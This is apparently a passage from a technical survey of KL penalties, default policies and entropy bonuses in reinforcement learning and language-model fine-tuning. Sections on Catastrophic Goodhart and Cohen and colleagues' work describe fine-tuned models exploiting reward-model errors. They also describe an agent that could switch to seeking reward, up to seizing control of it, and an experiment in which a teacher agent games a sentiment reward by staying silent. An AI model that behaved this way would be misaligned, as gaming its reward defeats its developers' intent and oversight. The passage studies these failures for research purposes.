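A default can also depend on a feature x of the state that the agent can use without an information cost. The best default is the average policy over all states that share the same x, and the cost falls by exactly I(X;A), the information that x carries about the action. In the example with two actions, suppose a warning light is on in 20% of states, including all the rare ones. When the light is off, the common action is always right and costs nothing. When it is on, each action is right half the time, and choosing correctly costs 0.693 nats. The perfect policy now costs 0.139 nats on average instead of 0.325.

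If the default policy could see the whole state, it could learn to match any policy, so no policy would be penalized and the theory would no longer describe a limited agent. A modeller therefore has to decide which information the agent can use without penalty. One candidate is what the agent already knows from the past. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine point out in *Robust Predictable Control* that an agent can use past information to avoid looking at new observations, and can steer towards states where decisions require few bits.

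When an agent has several tasks, the default policy can depend on the state but not the task. The best such default is the average policy across tasks in each state, and the remaining information cost measures how much the task changes the agent's behaviour there. Suppose a delivery robot can move in four directions and makes ten moves per trip. Nine moves follow a corridor common to every trip, and one is at a junction where four equally common destinations lie in different directions. Under a uniform default, the information cost of a trip is 10 × ln 4 = 13.9 nats. Under the shared default, it is only the 1.39 nats from the junction. On a new task, the robot already tends to follow the corridor, but it will be slow to learn a route that none of its earlier tasks required.

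Distral, a method from 2017 for training on several tasks, combines an entropy bonus with a KL penalty that transfers knowledge between tasks, as Grau-Moya and colleagues describe it. If the entropy bonus has price τ₁ and the penalty for leaving a shared default has price τ₂, the best policy in a single decision is proportional to

ρ(a)^(τ₂/(τ₁ + τ₂)) exp(Q(a)/(τ₁ + τ₂))

The entropy bonus flattens the default policy. If the bonus and the penalty for departing from the default have equal weight, a shared default that chooses one of two actions 90% of the time has the same effect as one that chooses it 75% of the time. This makes the default easier to override on a new task.

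Engineers also use "behavior priors", learned policies that guide another agent's training. These are often learned from recordings of an expert, so they reflect the expert's knowledge and its limits. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation*, instead train a generative model on the agent's own experience and push it to propose actions with high estimated values. In each state, the algorithm pulls a soft actor-critic policy towards the best of several proposals. The strength of the pull depends on how much better that proposal looks than the agent's own action, and is zero if it looks no better. An information cost would apply whether or not the proposal looked better. This kind of prior therefore serves to teach the agent rather than to model limited resources, and it relies on the critic to identify good actions.

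### The previous policy as default

In a problem with only one state, the average policy is the policy itself, so its complexity is always zero. The Blahut–Arimoto iteration then reduces to

πₖ₊₁(a) ∝ πₖ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

Each new policy uses the previous one as its default. If Q stays the same, k rounds starting from a uniform policy give probabilities proportional to exp(kQ(a)/τ), which is the Boltzmann policy at temperature τ/k. With rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the probability of the better action is 0.731 after one round, 0.881 after two and 0.993 after five. If the default were always uniform, it would stay at 0.731.

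Many training methods apply this idea to problems with many states by using the previous policy in each state as the default. Trust-region methods limit how far the policy can move in one update. With a limit of 0.01 nats, an agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability can raise the probability of the better one to only about 57% in one update, however large the difference in reward. After enough updates, it can still learn to always take the better action.

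Maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO, 2018) belongs to the same family but uses the two distributions differently from soft Q-learning. Grau-Moya and colleagues explain that a maximum-entropy agent acts with the policy that departs from the default, while the default only helps define the objective. In MPO, the improved distribution is temporary, and the algorithm uses it to train the policy that served as the default.

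These methods penalize changes to the policy during training. Once the policy stops changing, the penalty is zero, even if the policy is perfectly precise and responds to every detail of the state. The penalty could describe an agent that finds it hard to change its habits, but not one for which each decision takes effort. The moving default also lets errors in successive value estimates partly average out, a benefit unrelated to limited resources. If the default stays fixed, as when developers train a language model against a frozen copy of itself, the penalty for departing from it remains after the policy has settled.

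## Pretrained language models as the default policy

A pretrained language model is already a policy. It has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by sampling one token after another. Developers then fine-tune it with a reward for complete texts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. In mathematics and programming, the reward can often come from software that checks the answer. In both cases, developers commonly add a penalty for departing from the original model.

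### The free energy of a text

Let ρ(y|x) be the probability that the original model answers prompt x with text y. The fine-tuned model π maximizes

Σ π(y|x) R(x, y) − τ KL(π‖ρ)

This is the one-shot free-energy problem with a whole text as the action, so the solution is the original model reweighted by exp(reward/τ):

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the original model is right 20% of the time. The best policy is right 40% of the time at τ = 1 and 97% of the time at τ = 0.2. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so a solution method that was three times as common as another stays three times as common.

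The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up:

log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) = Σ log(π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)/ρ(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)), summed over tokens

The information cost of a text, averaged over the texts that π writes, is therefore the sum of the costs of its tokens. An average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

Generating text is a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action appends a token. Transitions are deterministic and there is usually no discounting, so Todorov's linear equation applies. The desirability of an unfinished text is the average of exp(R/τ) over the endings the original model would generate. The best policy multiplies each token's original probability by the desirability after the token divided by the desirability before it. In the example with τ = 0.2, a token that raises the original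 model's chance of a correct answer from 20% to 40% becomes almost twice as likely.

Developers have to estimate the information cost from sampled texts, and their choice of method affects training. RLHF usually subtracts the log-ratio log(π/ρ) from the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO widely used for reasoning models, adds a different estimate, ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π), directly to the training loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that both estimates are right on average but that GRPO's gives the wrong gradient. The paper's formula implies that, for a single token, GRPO follows the gradient of KL(ρ‖π) instead of KL(π‖ρ). In the paper's tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the correct gradient led to better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

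### Evidence or cost

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that reward maximization is the wrong framework for this objective. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. This is undesirable because a language model should be able to write more than one text.

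Their alternative is to treat the reward as evidence. If the rewards are shifted so that none is positive, exp(R(y)/τ) can be treated as the probability that text y meets some standard, such as being inoffensive. With ρ as the prior, Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each text, given that it meets the standard, that is proportional to ρ(y) exp(R(y)/τ). This is the Boltzmann policy. As in soft actor-critic, training moves the network towards the closest approximation of this policy it can represent, which statisticians call variational inference.

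Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution. They note that maximizing reward without the penalty tends to produce repetitive, degenerate text. Another method, which minimizes a different divergence from a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as RLHF.

Both readings use the same formulas but explain the remaining randomness differently. If the penalty is an information cost, the agent would write only the best texts once the penalty was removed. If the reward is evidence, the variety is part of the goal, and τ sets how much weight the evidence gets, so halving τ counts the same evidence twice. The update is therefore ordinary Bayesian inference only if R/τ is the logarithm of a probability, and a preference score has no natural scale that would make it one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through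 a Bayesian Lens* (2026) accordingly describes the update as generalized Bayes.

Interpreting the penalty as an information cost fits sampling better than training. Finding a text with probability e⁻¹⁰ by sampling from the original model takes about 22,000 attempts on average, so its 10 nats reflect real computational effort. Once fine-tuning has made that text likely, generating it takes no more computation than generating any other text of the same length. The penalty then measures distance from the original model and is a poor measure of the effort needed to produce each answer.

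Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing τ. It also doesn't explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. The Boltzmann formula gives this relation in the simple case where rewards under the original model are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ, reweighting raises the mean by σ²/τ at a divergence of σ²/(2τ²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). A divergence of ten nats therefore raises the mean reward by about 4.5 standard deviations. However, this compares the best policies at different temperatures, and a single training run may follow another path.

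### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Reward models make mistakes, and developers hope that a model that stays close to the original won't exploit those mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it does depends on how often extreme errors occur. They write the measured reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

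If rewards are heavy-tailed under the original model, a policy can reach any desired average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from that model. It does this by making extremely high-scoring texts slightly more common. The table shows the information cost, in nats, of two such changes, each of which raises the average reward by at least about 10.

| Chance that the reward exceeds t | Rewards above 1,000 made 1% likely | Rewards above 1,000,000 made 0.001% likely |
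|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same gain with almost no KL divergence from the pretrained model by favoring texts with rarer and larger errors. Nearly all the texts it produces are unchanged, so average true utility barely changes if that utility is light-tailed. The sum Z is also infinite at every temperature, so no Boltzmann policy exists.

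The opposite result requires stronger assumptions. If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility is unbounded, the best policy's true utility grows without bound as τ falls to zero. Kwa and colleagues doubt that error is independent of utility in practice. They suggest that dependence explains why true quality fell in earlier experiments as training raised the reward model's score, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

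In a test for heavy tails in two open reward models, most of the score distributions were close to normal, and one was ambiguous. The best text from an adversarial search was so unlikely that giving it a probability of 1% would require 13.4 nats, and this would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts.

The theorem also shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both reward and divergence, which might still improve true utility. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out the heavy-tailed problem but not other errors. Evidence that the penalty itself prevents such errors is weak. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a comparison in which training with an explicit penalty achieved higher measured reward than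 early stopping at the same divergence, but no higher true reward.

### Defaults that imitate people

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that remains when rewards are bounded. The original model is only an imitation of the people whose behaviour developers trust. Suppose these people never take a certain action, but the original model and the fine-tuned agent both give it a probability of 0.001. The agent's divergence from the original model can be zero while its divergence from the people is infinite.

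Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the people and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event first occurs, and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ times that of the original hypothesis. After the event, the agent can therefore switch to reward-seeking at a total information cost of at most 20 × ln 2 = 13.9 nats, however long it acts. More training data help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

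The argument assumes that getting nearly maximal reward would be harmful, for example because the agent would have to seize control of its reward, and that the agent is capable enough to find a way to do it. Because no real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, Cohen and colleagues tested one part of the argument, whether a small KL divergence is enough for an agent to redirect an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show.

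In the experiment, the agent played a teacher and earned reward when a student's replies had positive sentiment. The Mixtral-8x7B base model generated the student's replies and served as the teacher's default policy. A special network design kept the teacher's divergence from this default within a fixed budget over a 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also stayed silent and the sentiment model scored silence as neutral. With 10 nats, it sometimes did this. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model's conversations over the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

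Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which the original model itself assigned a high probability to more silence. With the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence. A budget of 10 nats allows any behaviour to which the default gives a probability of 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are persistently silent even that often.

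Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic default, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. If one of those hypotheses describes the people correctly, the agent diverges from this default at least as much as it diverges from the people, so limiting its divergence from the default also limits its divergence from the people. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this default efficiently.

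A default can also contain shortcuts that a flawed reward favours. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that the penalty applies to writing texts that are unlikely under the default, not to abandoning good ones, so a model can collapse onto such shortcuts with little penalty. Keeping only a tenth of the default's probability mass incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats for a whole text. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), models earned reward for their own certainty, and a small penalty slowed the resulting collapse but did not prevent it.

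### Stochastic Blahut–Arimoto

The default policy can itself be updated. In *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, Ortega (2024) proposes retraining the original model on those of its own samples that pass a reward-based test. A sample passes with probability exp((R − R*)/τ), where R is its reward, R* is the highest possible reward and τ is the temperature, so accepted samples follow the Boltzmann policy. At a low temperature, the test may reject almost every sample.

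The algorithm therefore samples at a high temperature, fine-tunes the default on the accepted texts, and repeats. It stops when every text in a batch would also pass the test at the lower target temperature.

Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Sampling directly at τ = 0.1 takes about 960 draws per accepted text, and 96% of the accepted texts are correct. At τ = 1, it takes fewer than three draws, and each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e. If retraining after each round matches the distribution of accepted texts exactly, ten rounds also make 96% of the accepted texts correct, with fewer than 30 draws per accepted text in total.

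The stopping rule doesn't stop the process at exactly the target temperature. With a large batch, the process can continue until nearly all texts are correct, and the total divergence from the original model isn't penalized at a fixed rate. Prompts are another difficulty because they come from users and the reward doesn't determine which ones appear. Ortega notes that the procedure would bias a model that has to respond to them. He leaves the version for prompts unfinished and reports no experiments.

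### The penalty in reasoning models since 2025

Developers of reasoning models disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys attempts to reproduce an influential reasoning model. Six projects in the survey left the penalty out or found it unnecessary, and two kept it. One of the six, Skywork-OR1, found that the penalty held the model so close to the original that its score on competition mathematics stopped improving.

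*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the main reasons for dropping the penalty. A program that checks answers stays reliable when the language model's style changes, whereas a learned reward model may not, and keeping a second copy of the language model to compute the penalty takes memory. The penalty also leaves some errors, such as the 3% of wrong answers in the example with τ = 0.2. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty that preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers without limiting their total probability.

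The experimental results are mixed. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty raised GRPO's average accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.0%. In *APO* (2025), an image-reasoning model learned faster without the penalty but later got worse, and it scored lower on general benchmarks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.

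In theory, even a tiny penalty can matter because it preserves the original proportions among correct answers. Without it, every mixture of correct answers is equally good, and the training process determines which one the model learns. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model then collapses to the valid strategies that were most likely at the start, which is one way entropy falls in such models.

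Some developers adjust the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *expo* (2026) weakens the penalty when the model is failing and strengthens it when the model is succeeding.

A fixed default may also fail to keep good answers available during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the original model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time, yet policy-gradient training makes that answer exponentially rare before recovering it. Average reward rises throughout the decline. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent this, because it must be weak for the final policy to be nearly optimal.

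Huang and colleagues show that repeatedly resetting the default to the latest policy avoids the problem. Each stage can use a strong penalty, and the series still reaches the best policy. The paper identifies explicit resets in ProRL and DeepSeek's methods, and implicit ones in the training of the Kimi models. But resetting removes any limit on the total distance from the original model, so the penalty can't keep a model from eventually exploiting errors in its reward.

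## Does the entropy term make an agent explore?

The papers that introduced soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic give exploration as a main reason for the entropy bonus. In the theory of bounded rationality, an agent acts randomly only because it lacks the resources to be more precise. This randomness may or may not help it discover something new, depending on the task and on what "exploration" means.

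### Four meanings of exploration

Exploration can mean random variation in action, so that the agent sometimes takes an action other than the one it currently estimates to be best. It can also mean keeping several good options open, as when a robot that knows two routes to a goal continues to use both. In a more demanding sense, it means planning to reach informative states, even if the steps on the way bring no reward. Finally, it can mean covering the state space, so that the agent visits as many different states as possible.

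The entropy term directly adds randomness to the agent's actions. With a uniform default policy, it also keeps the agent from settling on one of several equally good actions, because the Boltzmann policy gives them equal probability. It doesn't make the agent plan to gather information, so any coverage of states and actions it brings is accidental.

Coverage depends on a different entropy. Let μ(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. The entropy of its state–action visits then has two parts:

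H(visits) = H(μ) + Σ μ(s) H(π(·|s))

The entropy bonus rewards only the entropy of the policy, H(π), not the entropy of the visited states, H(μ). *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) describes the two quantities as mathematically related but not interchangeable.

For example, suppose that every episode lasts 20 steps and the agent chooses between two actions at each step. Moving right takes it along a chain of 20 states, and the only reward lies beyond the last one. Moving left takes it to a dead end, where neither action has any effect until the episode ends. An agent that has seen no reward values both actions equally, so it chooses each with equal probability and reaches the reward in one of every 2²⁰ (about a million) episodes on average. Its policy has the maximum entropy of 0.693 nats in every state, yet the agent leaves the chain on the first move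 in half of its episodes and gets as far as the eleventh state in only one in 1,024.

Wider coverage of this chain requires less randomness in most states. The agent can leave at any of the 20 states or reach the end, so there are 21 possible outcomes. To make them equally likely, it would have to move right with probability 20/21 in the first state, 19/20 in the second, and so on down to 1/2 in the last. This policy reaches the end once in 21 episodes, although its entropy in the first state is only 0.19 nats.

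If a move to the left ended the episode instead, an agent with an entropy bonus and no discounting would adopt exactly this policy once it knew the layout, because prolonging the episode would let it collect more bonuses, as described earlier. An agent with an information cost would still act uniformly.

### No reward for learning

The entropy term can make an agent explore, but only as a side effect, because nothing in the free-energy objective depends on what the agent doesn't know. Two actions with equal estimated values and equal default probabilities are equally likely, even if the agent has tried one a thousand times and the other never.

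Still and Precup make this point from within the bounded-rationality approach in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*. They maximize return at a fixed policy complexity, obtain the Boltzmann policy with a learned default, and remark that the theory is "lacking any notion of curiosity". They therefore add a reward for predictive information, which is the mutual information between the current state-action pair and the next state. This reward favours actions whose results differ from the agent's average experience. Even at zero temperature, when the agent no longer acts randomly, it still weighs predictive information against the original reward.

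In one of their examples, which has two states, the agent can reliably stay in the first state or leave it, but in the second state both actions lead to either state with equal probability. With no rewards, their criterion makes the agent leave the first state a quarter of the time, so it continues to visit both. Even this criterion doesn't strictly reward learning, because the agent keeps leaving at the same rate even though it knows all the transition probabilities and has nothing left to learn.

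### One unknown action

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) presents maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. The method treats exp(reward/τ) as proportional to the probability that a step is "optimal", then infers which actions an optimal agent would have taken. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows with a simple counterexample that the agent does not choose each action according to its belief that the action is best, although this wording suggests that it does.

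An agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second either always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. All the others give 0.999. Trying the second action once reveals its reward, so an agent with enough rounds ahead should try it immediately. It loses nothing if the action is worth 2 and loses 3 if the action is worth −2, an average loss of 1.5.

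The soft agent uses only the expected reward of the unknown action, which is 0, so it treats that action like one known to be worth 0. With ten actions, a uniform default and τ = 0.2, it chooses the unknown action about once in 1,330 rounds, although that action has a 50% chance of being the best. The average wait before it first tries the action grows exponentially as the temperature is lowered. A higher temperature shortens the wait, but even a completely random agent with N actions needs N rounds on average, or ten in this example.

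Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does much better. Before each episode, it draws one possible world from its beliefs and acts as if it were real. Its average loss in this problem is 2, for any number of actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues also give an upper limit of 2.2 on the loss of K-learning, a method that keeps the Boltzmann policy but accounts for uncertainty.

K-learning averages exp(Q/τ) over the agent's beliefs, whereas soft Q-learning averages Q and then takes the exponential. At τ = 0.2, switching from soft Q-learning to K-learning raises the unknown action's weight from exp(0) = 1 to (e¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁰)/2 ≈ 11,013, and its probability from 0.08% to 89%. After one try the agent knows the reward, and the weight becomes either e¹⁰ or almost zero.

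The same log-and-exponential formula overvalues gambles when an agent applies it to chance. That overvaluation persists, because a fair coin stays random however often the agent tosses it. Here the overvaluation is useful because it disappears once the agent has learned the answer. In larger problems, K-learning approximates the calculation by adding σ²/(2τn) to the expected reward, where σ is a constant, τ is the temperature, which changes on a fixed schedule, and n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.

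### DeepSea

DeepSea is a test task that poses the chain's difficulty on a grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner of an N × N grid, and at every step it drops one row and chooses left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom-right corner, which the agent can reach only by moving right every time. On a 20 × 20 grid, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. A soft agent that has learned the penalty for moving right but hasn't yet found the reward succeeds slightly less often.

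O'Donoghue and colleagues tested soft Q-learning, K-learning and Thompson sampling on grids of increasing size. Only K-learning and Thompson sampling coped well with large grids. Versions with small neural networks gave closely matching results. In these versions, K-learning and Thompson sampling used an ensemble of 20 networks to represent uncertainty. On a broader set of tests, soft Q-learning was significantly worse at the tasks that required exploration.

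DeepSea's designers built it to defeat random exploration, so it provides little evidence about how often real tasks have this structure. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that soft methods can perform extremely well when exploration isn't the limiting factor.

### Uncertainty about whole paths

Even correct beliefs about each action aren't enough for efficient exploration. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a chain whose last state is worth either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Each move to the right gives a tiny negative reward, and the agent can leave at any point with zero reward. In every state, moving right is the best action with probability ½. An agent that moves right with this probability takes time exponential in the chain's length to reach the end, as does soft Q-learning.

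Moving right a few times and then leaving can't be the best plan, whether the last state is good or bad. The agent should go all the way if it is good and leave at once if it is bad. An agent that has already moved right should therefore act on the belief that justified its first move and keep moving right. With this rule, it reaches the end after two episodes on average, as does Thompson sampling.

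Tarbouriech and colleagues conclude that the agent needs the probability that the best policy visits state s and takes action a there. This is usually too expensive to calculate, so their method, VAPOR, approximates it by choosing the visit frequencies λ(s, a) that maximize

Σ λ(s, a) [r(s, a) + σ(s, a) √(−2 log λ(s, a))]

Here r is the expected reward and σ measures the agent's uncertainty about it. The second term in the bracket equals the sum of an uncertainty bonus, σ²/(2τ), and an entropy bonus, −τ log λ. Each state–action pair has its own temperature, τ = σ/√(−2 log λ). If σ = 1 and the agent visits a pair 1% of the time (λ = 0.01), the total bonus is 3.03 and the temperature is 0.33.

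VAPOR keeps an entropy term, but it uses the entropy of the agent's visits and sets the temperature in proportion to the agent's uncertainty, so the term vanishes as the agent learns. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that VAPOR's total loss grows roughly with the square root of time, whereas soft Q-learning's can grow in proportion to time. On DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning on the larger grids.

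The entropy of visits is hard to optimize in large systems. The Atari experiments therefore used VAPOR-lite, which adds a bonus for uncertainty and weights the ordinary policy entropy by the same uncertainty. Across 57 games, VAPOR-lite reached the peak score of a standard actor-critic in about half as many frames, and that of the same actor-critic with a fixed entropy bonus in about two-thirds as many. The smaller advantage over the second agent suggests that the fixed bonus helped somewhat.

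### Where randomness does help

The best evidence that the entropy term helps an agent explore comes from tasks with several good options. In the snake and maze tasks described earlier, soft Q-learning succeeded in every run, while DDPG sometimes failed.

A soft agent halfway between two equally good goals picks a direction at random. A few steps later, one goal is closer and its soft value is higher, so the agent tends to keep heading towards it. Its paths vary but are purposeful, unlike the aimless moves in the chain. But the agent must already have learned that these directions are valuable, and in the snake task it earned reward for speed long before it found the finish line.

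Keeping options open can also make a pretrained policy a better starting point for fine-tuning, which Cohen and colleagues list among the benefits found in earlier work. Suppose a robot has learned to run in four directions and chooses each equally often. If a new task rewards only running north, the robot has a 94% chance of running north at least once in its first ten episodes. A robot that had settled on running east might never do so. This benefit requires a policy that can represent all four options, but soft actor-critic's Gaussian policy often settles on one.

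In continuous control, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) call noise around the current policy "aimless exploration" in *Careful at Estimation and Bold at Exploration*. Their method trains two critics, explores according to the higher of the two predictions and learns from the lower. If the critics value an action at 5 and 3, the agent explores as if it were worth 5. The higher prediction equals the average plus half the difference, so actions on which the critics disagree receive a bonus, much as uncertain actions do in K-learning. The method scored about 8,000 on the simulated Humanoid robot in three million steps, which Chen and colleagues describe as a massive improvement. They kept the entropy term, so the gain came from directing the random exploration.

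More recent results are consistent with a limited benefit. Without any entropy term, discrete soft actor-critic fails on Atari games. This may be partly because it explores poorly, although unstable policy updates could also explain the failure. Zhang and colleagues found that the same preference for random states helped an agent get around a wall but sent a vehicle off its path.

### Falling entropy in reasoning models

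A good default policy can make the chain much easier. An agent whose default moves right 90% of the time reaches the end of the 20-state chain about once in eight episodes. A pretrained language model is often a good default because it already solves some problems often enough for random sampling to find correct answers. The main danger during training is that the model's outputs become less varied before it discovers better methods.

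In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a penalty for diverging from the original model. Entropy per token fell sharply at the start and continued towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, both figures were above 93%.

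A loss of variety matters because the model can learn only from answers that it samples. Cui and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt. A method that the model uses 1% of the time appears in about 8% of sets of eight, but if the model uses it only 0.1% of the time, it appears in about 0.8%.

They also fitted a simple curve to the relationship between validation performance R and entropy H:

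R = −a exp(H) + b

The coefficients a and b depend on the model and the data. Exp(H) can be read as the effective number of tokens the model chooses among, and it falls to 1 when entropy reaches zero. The curve's predicted performance ceiling is therefore b − a. Cui and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model improves by giving up entropy and stops improving when it has none left.

Such a correlation doesn't show that falling entropy stops the learning. Giving more probability to correct answers usually lowers entropy, so entropy and performance would level off together if the model had learned what it could from the data. The formula also can't hold under every method of controlling entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the model's entropy started at 0.366 nats per token. If the formula always held, keeping entropy at 0.2 nats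 would prevent half of the possible improvement, and keeping it at 0.366 would prevent all of it. Entropy control can therefore raise performance only if it changes the relationship between entropy and performance.

Cui and colleagues trace the fall to a covariance. If training changes the logit of each token (its score before conversion to a probability) by a small amount δ, the entropy changes by approximately

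ΔH = −Cov(log π, δ)

Standard policy-gradient methods raise the logits of tokens with high advantages. If those tokens were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 nats. Raising the common token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.306, while raising the rare token's logit by 0.1 increases it to 0.345. In the experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

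Cui and colleagues propose two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that limit updates for the tokens that contribute most to this covariance. Clip-Cov blocks updates for a small random selection of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to those with the largest covariance. They report better results on mathematics with both.

The ordinary entropy bonus has a poor record in reinforcement learning for language models. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, attributes its weak or absent gains to the huge number of possible responses and the rarity of good ones. Shen's alternative, which computes entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusts the coefficient automatically, outperformed the baselines on mathematics. *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization* (2025) also adjusts the coefficient, and varies the bonus with problem difficulty. It sets the target entropy below the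 model's initial entropy to allow for the fall that comes with learning. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that a fixed coefficient can't follow changes in entropy during training.

*A Comparative Theoretical Analysis Of Entropy Control Methods In Reinforcement Learning* (Lei and Baehr, 2026) shows that the entropy bonus introduces a persistent bias across all tokens and leads to a suboptimal policy. Covariance-based methods affect only a few tokens, and their bias disappears if the coefficient gradually falls to zero. But the bias of an ordinary bonus also disappears as τ goes to zero, so this advantage is smaller than it sounds. An unbiased method also isn't necessarily better at finding new solutions.

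In other work from 2026, entropy and performance do not always move together. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* controls entropy by choosing which sampled answers contribute to each update. If training leaves out some of the answers with positive advantages, accuracy can improve while entropy stays constant or rises. *What Broke & Why* describes one training run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening. *Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* addresses the disagreement over whether to raise or lower entropy by proposing that the effect depends on how much the distributions of successful and unsuccessful answers differ.

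Entropy per token is also a poor measure of how many solution methods a model tries. As Taricco notes, high token entropy doesn't necessarily mean useful exploration of different lines of reasoning. Suppose one model chooses among four methods with its first token and then writes 499 predictable tokens. Its average entropy is 0.003 nats per token. Another model always uses the same method but chooses between two synonyms at every tenth token, for an average of 0.069 nats. A bonus for token entropy would favour the second model, although only the first tries different methods.

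## Robustness to changed rewards and changed dynamics

The other main reason given for the entropy bonus is robustness, which means that a policy still earns a good reward when the task differs from the one in training. A precise guarantee for changes in the reward follows from the free energy, but the known guarantee for changes in the dynamics (the transition probabilities) is much weaker.

### An adversary who pays for each change

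Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that maximizing free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary. The agent first commits to a policy π. The adversary then subtracts an amount δ(a) from the reward for each action (a negative δ raises the reward) and pays a charge that grows exponentially with the reductions. The adversary chooses δ to make the following total as small as possible:

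Σ π(a) [U(a) − δ(a)] + τ [Σ ρ(a) exp(δ(a)/τ) − 1]

Setting the derivative with respect to each δ(a) to zero gives ρ(a) exp(δ(a)/τ) = π(a), so the worst change is

δ(a) = τ log(π(a)/ρ(a))

With this δ, the sum in the charge equals Σ π(a) = 1, so the charge is zero. The average reduction is the information cost, τ KL(π‖ρ), and subtracting it leaves the free energy of π. The best policy in the game is therefore the Boltzmann policy. This is an instance of convex duality, which describes a curved function as the highest of many straight lines. Here the curved function is the information cost, and each δ gives one line.

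The charge is scaled as in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022). Ortega and Lee leave out the factor τ. Leaving it out adds the same constant to every action's final value, so the best policy doesn't change.

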